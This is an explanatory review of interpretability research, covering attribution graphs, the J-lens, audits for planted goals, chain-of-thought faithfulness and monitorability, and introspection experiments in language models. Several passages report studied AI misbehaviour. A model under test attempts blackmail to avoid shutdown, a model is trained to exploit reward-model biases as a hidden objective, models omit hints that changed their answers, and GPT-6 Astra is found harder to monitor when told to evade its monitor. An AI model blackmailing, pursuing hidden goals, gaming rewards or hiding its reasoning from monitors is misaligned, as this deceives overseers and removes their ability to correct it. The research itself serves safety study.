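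Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, considers at most 7,500 features per graph, partly because larger graphs don't fit easily in a computer's memory. A pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of connections, so people group related features by hand.

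Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing the real model. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state would not have produced the capital of California.

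### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "36+59=", Haiku follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate something like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

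When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation may not match its method.

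The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no sum. For instance, it helps Haiku predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 plus 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the label than the original sum, because the label came from arithmetic but correctly predicted the effect of the swap in a citation.

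### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word active before Haiku began the line that would end with that word. In the other half, either Haiku hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for it.

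The graph copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, which is a known gap. It shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model's attention went, so it didn't appear in the graph.

The checks can also be weaker than they look. The corrections force the copy to agree with the model on the prompt it was built for, so their agreement doesn't show that the two reach the answer in the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the model, they also hold the activations of some early layers at chosen values, which guarantees that the effects in those layers match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, such as to "Sacramento" or 1998, which the method doesn't guarantee. They also named and grouped the features before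 measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results.

### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method leaves out the diagram of connections and looks only for concepts that a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies this method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to later Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds a direction in each layer's activations. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text.

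To find these directions, the researchers measure how a tiny change to a layer's activations would affect the final layer at the same position and every later one. They average the results over a thousand texts, so that effects peculiar to one text mostly cancel out. Let h be the layer's activations, J the table of average effects, and U the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives each token a score of

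U·J·h

The tokens with the highest scores are the reading for that layer. Suppose a layer has only three activations, (3, 0.5, 2), and the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The scores are 3 and 0.5, so "spider" ranks higher. To swap the two concepts, a researcher exchanges the 3 and the 0.5 and leaves the 2 unchanged, which gives (0.5, 3, 2).

At most a few dozen of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the patterns that can be made by adding together a small number of them, usually up to 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but it has a large effect on some tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers show "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for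 "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A swap might also work along any other direction that carried the same information. To check this, the researchers found a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, although that part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the rest worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space later. This control is the best evidence that the model reasons with the contents of the J-space and doesn't just record them there.

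Other tasks bypass the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while scores for multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results.

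The lens can reveal reasons for a model's behaviour that matter in safety tests. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has the means to blackmail him. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but as it read the scenario, the lens showed tokens such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related concepts, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

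Monitoring only the J-space would miss anything a model does automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might be automatic too. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, such as "prompt injection". It shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers, and it sometimes returns tokens that nobody can interpret. Even a good reading is only a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and doesn't show how the model relates them.

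### What outside researchers accept and dispute

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. At Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues assessed the comparison and the experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, consider the finding a landmark. But they note that people can usually hold only three or four items in mind, and that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, which a language model largely lacks within a single step.

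Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question whether a language model has separate modules for a workspace to connect. This objection matters for the comparison with the brain and for arguments about consciousness, but much less for whether people can read the J-space.

Nanda, who wrote the third commentary, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens approximates it. His team reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Nanda suspects that some of the more detailed claims about the J-space have other explanations or won't hold for other models.

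Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the swaps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities and get "Paris" directly, without working out "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" for "China" would then work only because it replaced the direction for French things. If this were right, swapping the final answer should work about as well as swapping the middle step in the same layers. In Anthropic's tests, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, so Nanda thinks the simpler explanation is unlikely. However, the two swaps were about equally effective for some of the prompts his team tried on Qwen.

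Nanda points out that the lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithms. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21, then 42, then 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking in successively later layers. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model adds or multiplies. The graph for 36 + 59 partly explains how a model adds.

### Searching for a goal that someone planted

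In most of these studies, the researchers chose the examples and could tell what a sensible answer would look like. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a harder test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training. One supposed bias was toward chocolate in recipes, so when someone asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". It also acted on biases that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

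Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result is better evidence for the value of access than for any one method of reading a network. Outsiders who audit a commercial model rarely get its training data.

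Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model with this objective, but they already knew what the objective was. To their surprise, features for the biases were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing these features changed the model's answer about soup from "chocolate" to "vegetables". The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to have the same kind of goal. These results show that the tools can detect a planted goal, but people who already know the goal can recognise a clue that others would overlook.

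A 2026 benchmark called AuditBench, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked only by prompting the model and analysing its replies. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone didn't make the agent more successful. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended on how it had been planted, so success at finding planted goals may not carry over to goals that arise by accident.

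### When several explanations fit the same network

More than one explanation of the same network can pass every test. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, h1 counts the active inputs, h2 is 1 when both are active, and the output is h1 − 2·h2. The output also equals (h1 − h2) − h2, where h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is active. So the network can be described as counting the active inputs and subtracting 2 when both are active, or as checking whether at least one is active and subtracting 1 when both are.

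| x | y | count − 2 × both | at least one − both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Interventions can't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose the input is (1, 1), and someone changes "at least one" to 0 while keeping "both" at 1. The second description predicts an output of −1. Making this change in the network means setting h1 to 1 and leaving h2 at 1, which does give 1 − 2 = −1. The first description predicts the same output, because the count is now 1.

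*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports this problem in every kind of search it tried. Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour and then interpret it. The study found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. With this approach, several algorithms matched one network, and one algorithm matched several places in it.

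The second approach often uses a standard called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The match is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as h1 − h2. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm, under assumptions the paper calls reasonable.

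But a complicated map can do the algorithm's calculation itself. If a layer's activations differ for every input, a map could in effect look up the input and work out whatever variable the algorithm needs. The researcher would then mistakenly attribute the map's calculation to the network. Sutter and colleagues obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

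Researchers can allow only linear maps, which makes such accidental matches much harder to get. But a network might store some information in a nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers can at least try the same kind of map on a network with random weights, as they did for saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. If it fits equally well there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

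Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the stronger position that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. They also require explanations to describe causes inside the network and make claims that an experiment could prove false. These requirements would eliminate many bad explanations, but several could still tie for the highest faithfulness score.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers a more pragmatic reply, accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. This is enough in the exclusive-or example because the two descriptions predict the same result for every possible change to the hidden layer, so choosing one over the other can't lead to a wrong prediction. Several explanations become a problem when they match on the tests researchers have run but give different predictions for inputs nobody has tried. Researchers then have to find inputs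 where they differ, which may be difficult if the important cases are rare.

### Partial or complete understanding

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability probably won't reliably detect deception in advanced AI, but can still be one useful safeguard among several. His team shifted from trying to reverse engineer whole models to practical problems where it could measure progress, using the simplest method that worked. He judges the J-lens similarly, expecting it to give auditors hypotheses, raise many false alarms and miss some important things. He says that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything important. An incomplete reading is good enough for suggesting hypotheses. For example, an auditor who sees "fake" in the J-space can then test whether the model has recognised the scenario as artificial.

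Others still aim for complete explanations. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued later in 2025 that understanding a model's mechanisms matters most when we can't tell from its behaviour which explanation is right. For example, an honest model and one that acts honestly only to avoid being caught could give the same answers in every test. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding by finding smaller and smaller circuits that still account for a behaviour.

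Lindsey and colleagues give a different reason to start from the network rather than from a list of suspicions. They expect that as models become more capable, it will be harder to guess what to look for. Many of their own findings surprised them, including that the features for reward-model biases were constantly active. This is a good argument for tools that can reveal what researchers don't expect, and such tools can be valuable long before they explain everything.

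The two sides differ most over how much evidence of safety a clean result would provide. A partial reading can reveal a hidden goal but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and uses a tool that finds half of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A tool that found 99% of such goals would lower it to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present method found no problems, that would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model is safe. Nobody knows what share of the goals that researchers didn't plant any existing tool would find.

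## Whether a model's own account of its thinking can be trusted

Anyone can read what a language model writes about its own thinking, without special tools or access to its weights. If these accounts were reliable, people could learn a great deal about AI minds from them. How much to trust an account depends on why the model wrote it. A model may write out its working because it can't solve the problem otherwise. It may give reasons for an answer it has already reached. It may also report on its internal state, for example when someone asks which concept it is thinking about.

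### When a model has to think in writing

Before it replies, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this text must sometimes contain real reasoning. Inside a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, the model chooses a token, which it can then read from the first layer onwards. Earlier layers can therefore use a result from later layers only if the model writes it down.

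Suppose a model has 50 layers and each step of a calculation takes one layer. The model can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, as the J-lens showed Opus 4.5 doing. But if a calculation has 200 steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to write down an intermediate result at least three times. Those written results are part of the computation, so changing one should change the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the written reasoning of Claude models. The answers depended on that reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

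A model can solve an easy problem in its activations, without writing out its reasoning. It may still do so by habit, but the text need not mention what decided the answer. Korbak and colleagues hope that the most dangerous actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, need so much planning that some of it must appear in writing, but they accept that this is an open question. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it could give words meanings that people don't know, though Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text. A model could also write down harmless steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations.

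The paper, by about 40 authors, many of them from rival AI companies, calls the chance to monitor this text "fragile". Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it decides. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they fear that new architectures might let models reason at length without words. To track such changes, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text covers the reasoning behind the answer.

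### How often models mention a hint

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

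Young tested 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The table compares some of his results with those of two 2025 studies, Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and one by Chen and colleagues. For the latter, the table uses the figures Young reports.

| Model | Study | How often the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | Chua and Evans | 7% |
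| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1's three rates differ widely, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. To explain why his rate differs from Chen's, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

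The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method used to judge their reasoning. Young used a Claude model to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and it judged that 69.7% of 10,276 did. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the figure at 82.6%. For hints about the professor, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. That was the second-lowest rate among the five kinds of text hint under the first method, and the highest under the second. Comparisons between kinds of hint are therefore unreliable. Both methods did find large differences between models, though a model's size explained little of them.

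Young also searched the final answers for key words and found that they mentioned the hint about 29% of the time, compared with 88% for the reasoning. He takes this to mean that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than one who also sees the reasoning.

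These experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, an objection Korbak and colleagues also make. Young ran each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, the test would wrongly penalize the model for not mentioning a hint it hadn't used.

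Models also give misleading reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary answers. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, and then argue the opposite when someone reverses the question. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less than other models, but still did so at times.

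Training can make the omissions worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for correct answers to arithmetic problems that came with hints. The hints were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made it mention the hints much more often, so the omission isn't inevitable.

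### The finding on GPT-6 Astra

Companies already monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning, but it calls this an "additional layer" of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well.

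Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In the company's wider tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. The finding shows that a more capable model can be harder to monitor, as Korbak and colleagues had feared, but not that Astra usually hides its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

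### Reasons given afterwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but its attribution graph did not show that method. People do something similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews a 1931 experiment that closely resembles the hint tests. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds.

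Most participants said the idea had just come to them, or something similar. One psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same kind of error in everyday choices. They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

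Their explanation is that people infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than observing them. One of their studies supports this well. Students read a passage from a novel, and 86% of those who saw a description of a messy crib said it had increased the emotional impact, though it had made no measurable difference. Students who read a version without the description predicted almost the same effect, so those who had read it showed no sign of knowing more about how it had affected them.

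Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say their studies don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's long dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of how divided psychologists were over introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves later. Similarly, there is reason to put more trust in a chain of thought that a model needs to do a task than in an explanation it adds afterwards.

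A mind that gives misleading explanations can still be understood, because experimenters can find the causes of its behavior without relying on its account. For example, they can remove a hint from a model's prompt and run the model again to see whether its answer changes.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to test explanations of ordinary behaviour. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random whole number. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but it multiplied by the first and added the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 produced numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". This supports the explanation that the names misled it. The same method can test an explanation from any source, including the model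 itself.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In this test, tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions beyond what it could infer from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Such tools have, however, helped auditors find goals that researchers planted in models.

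Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better than training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, which had mixed results. The models trained to predict improved on new kinds of prompts and at saying whether they would have answered differently without a hint. Better predictions don't show that a model is observing itself, since it could learn to predict its behaviour as an outsider would.

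### Asking a model what is on its mind

To test whether a model can observe itself, researchers need to know the right answer. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by inserting a known concept into the activations. To get a pattern for bread, for instance, he recorded the activations of a Claude model when a prompt asked about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. If v is the resulting pattern and h is the activations at one layer, the insertion changes them to

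h + s·v

where s sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

When a concept was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, Anthropic's public models never reported one. A positive report was therefore good evidence of an inserted concept, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that nothing had been inserted.

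Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. The inserted patterns didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. The model also reported something unusual before it had mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. But he did not show directly that the model forms a representation of its own state, and he warns that the model may have made up other details, such as how the thought felt.

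In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say the word. It then invented a reason for having thought of bread, much as Maier's subjects invented reasons for having thought of the pendulum.

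Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They again found no false alarms in a few dozen trials without an insertion. At the best layers, Qwen detected an insertion 54% of the time and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted.

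Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd but cannot identify what it is. When a model names the inserted concept correctly, this may be because the insertion itself makes the model more likely to mention that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, since the model does detect something and then makes up an explanation.

Even the detection is less clear than the lack of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen answered yes just as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received a thought. At one of the layers where it did distinguish the two questions, an insertion still led it to answer yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported inserted thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the effect.

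*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the further possibility that a model may be sensitive to irregular activations without representing them as its own state, much as a thermostat responds to heat without representing that it is doing so. In a test described in *Latent Introspection* (2026), models couldn't reliably tell changes to their activations from matched changes to their input. Being able to notice irregularities would also be of limited use to a model in reporting its ordinary thoughts, which aren't irregular.

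Models' ability to detect inserted concepts depends heavily on training and wording. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, find that it comes largely from training after pretraining. In *Latent Introspection*, a document about introspection improved detection in one model but cut accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained directly on the task, learned to name inserted concepts that had not appeared in its training. However, such training may give a model a special method for this one task instead of revealing a general ability to observe itself.

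In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept themselves, so they could tell whether a report was right. To check what a model says about its ordinary thoughts, they would need an independent reading of its activations, which the J-lens provides for some concepts.

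## Whether future systems will be easier or harder to know

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so AI systems don't automatically become easier to understand as they improve. But engineers can choose a training setup that produces a more readable network, though this used to make the network much weaker. According to a survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), transparent models were long limited to simple types such as linear regression, which couldn't handle complex language tasks. Newer designs try to make language models readable with less loss of ability.

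### Networks with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary language model may have thousands of connections, and understanding what it does means considering all of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI to have far fewer connections. After each training step, the program set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

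They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

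Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. After eight tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.125 and two give 0.25, so the circuit distinguishes a simple list from a nested one. But after 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05. The researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had looked for is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

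Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, some parts still had several functions. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers doubt that such networks will ever match the best ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. In an early test, they changed the value that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type.

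Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people could understand single weights. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when that weight matters. The researchers then removed the weight and restored it only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule could apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight where the rule applied had to reverse at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else had to reverse no more than 25%. For example, if removing a weight raised the loss by 0.010, a rule within the limit on text would pass if restoring the weight where the rule applied lowered the loss by 0.008 and restoring it everywhere else lowered the loss by 0.001.

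In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably predicted when they mattered on text the language model hadn't seen. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Features that the network has to use

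A sparse autoencoder may find features that the model itself doesn't use. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building the dictionary of features into the model. Before each multilayer perceptron, their ParityTransformer rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, and the perceptron receives only that sum.

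Storing such a large dictionary at every layer would normally take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number. Each coordinate depends on certain binary digits of that number, and is positive if they contain an even count of 1s and negative if the count is odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate based on the first and last digits is positive, while one based on only the last digit is negative. The directions start without meaning, and training determines what the model uses each one for.

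The ParityTransformer's features were about as good as a sparse autoencoder's for detecting known properties, and better for steering the model. Mack and colleagues estimate that a version with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. This is still a lot, though far less than sparse weights require.

The company Guide Labs claims a much smaller penalty for making its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it on text labelled with about 33,000 concepts, as they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before the output, the model divides its activations into named concepts, unnamed concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. On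 average, Steerling came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

However, the concepts appear only at the end of the network. Researchers can see how they determine the next token but not how the earlier layers computed which concepts applied. The paper's measure of how much the concepts contribute also counts unnamed concepts. If a token gets 2 points from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, the measure is 90%, although the named concepts contributed only 40%.

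In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) builds neurons that work like simple logical statements. Each takes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and computes either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). The neuron is easiest to read when both values are close to 0 or 1, so Oskin adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v.

The penalty at first made the network worse and less readable. It is zero for a value that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, but also for a value that is always 1, which carries no information. Training mostly produced values of the second kind, and only 2% were both decisive and responsive to the input. After Oskin penalised values that hardly varied and let each neuron keep some ordinary behaviour, the figure rose to 78%. Any network trained to score well on a measure of readability can likewise become harder to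 understand as its score improves.

Even in the improved model, a neuron's contribution to the output matched a nameable category of words in only 38.7% of cases. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one, but it had only 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each version once.

### Whether size makes networks easier to read

Cammarata thinks larger networks have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Results from the new designs offer some indirect support. When Gao and colleagues made a sparse model larger without adding nonzero weights, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller. Madsen and colleagues found that models trained with more compute detected the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

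Neither result directly tests Cammarata's claim about ordinary networks, because the larger sparse models had fewer connections per neuron and the Steerling models received labels for the concepts they had to detect. Gao and colleagues also say it is still difficult to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A larger network also contains more to read. If each neuron takes half as long to understand but there are ten times as many, the work still increases fivefold.

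### AI agents as interpreters

People can't spend a day on every circuit in a large model, so researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits in small transformers. These transformers were built to carry out known programs, so the researchers knew what each part did. An agent examined a part, proposed a function for it and tested the proposal by intervening on the network.

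The best agent put 79% of the parts into the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best result for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%, but the agents' written descriptions of individual parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with sensible guesses and made most of their mistakes when testing those guesses. Some planned incomplete tests, and almost half of the code that one agent ran failed.

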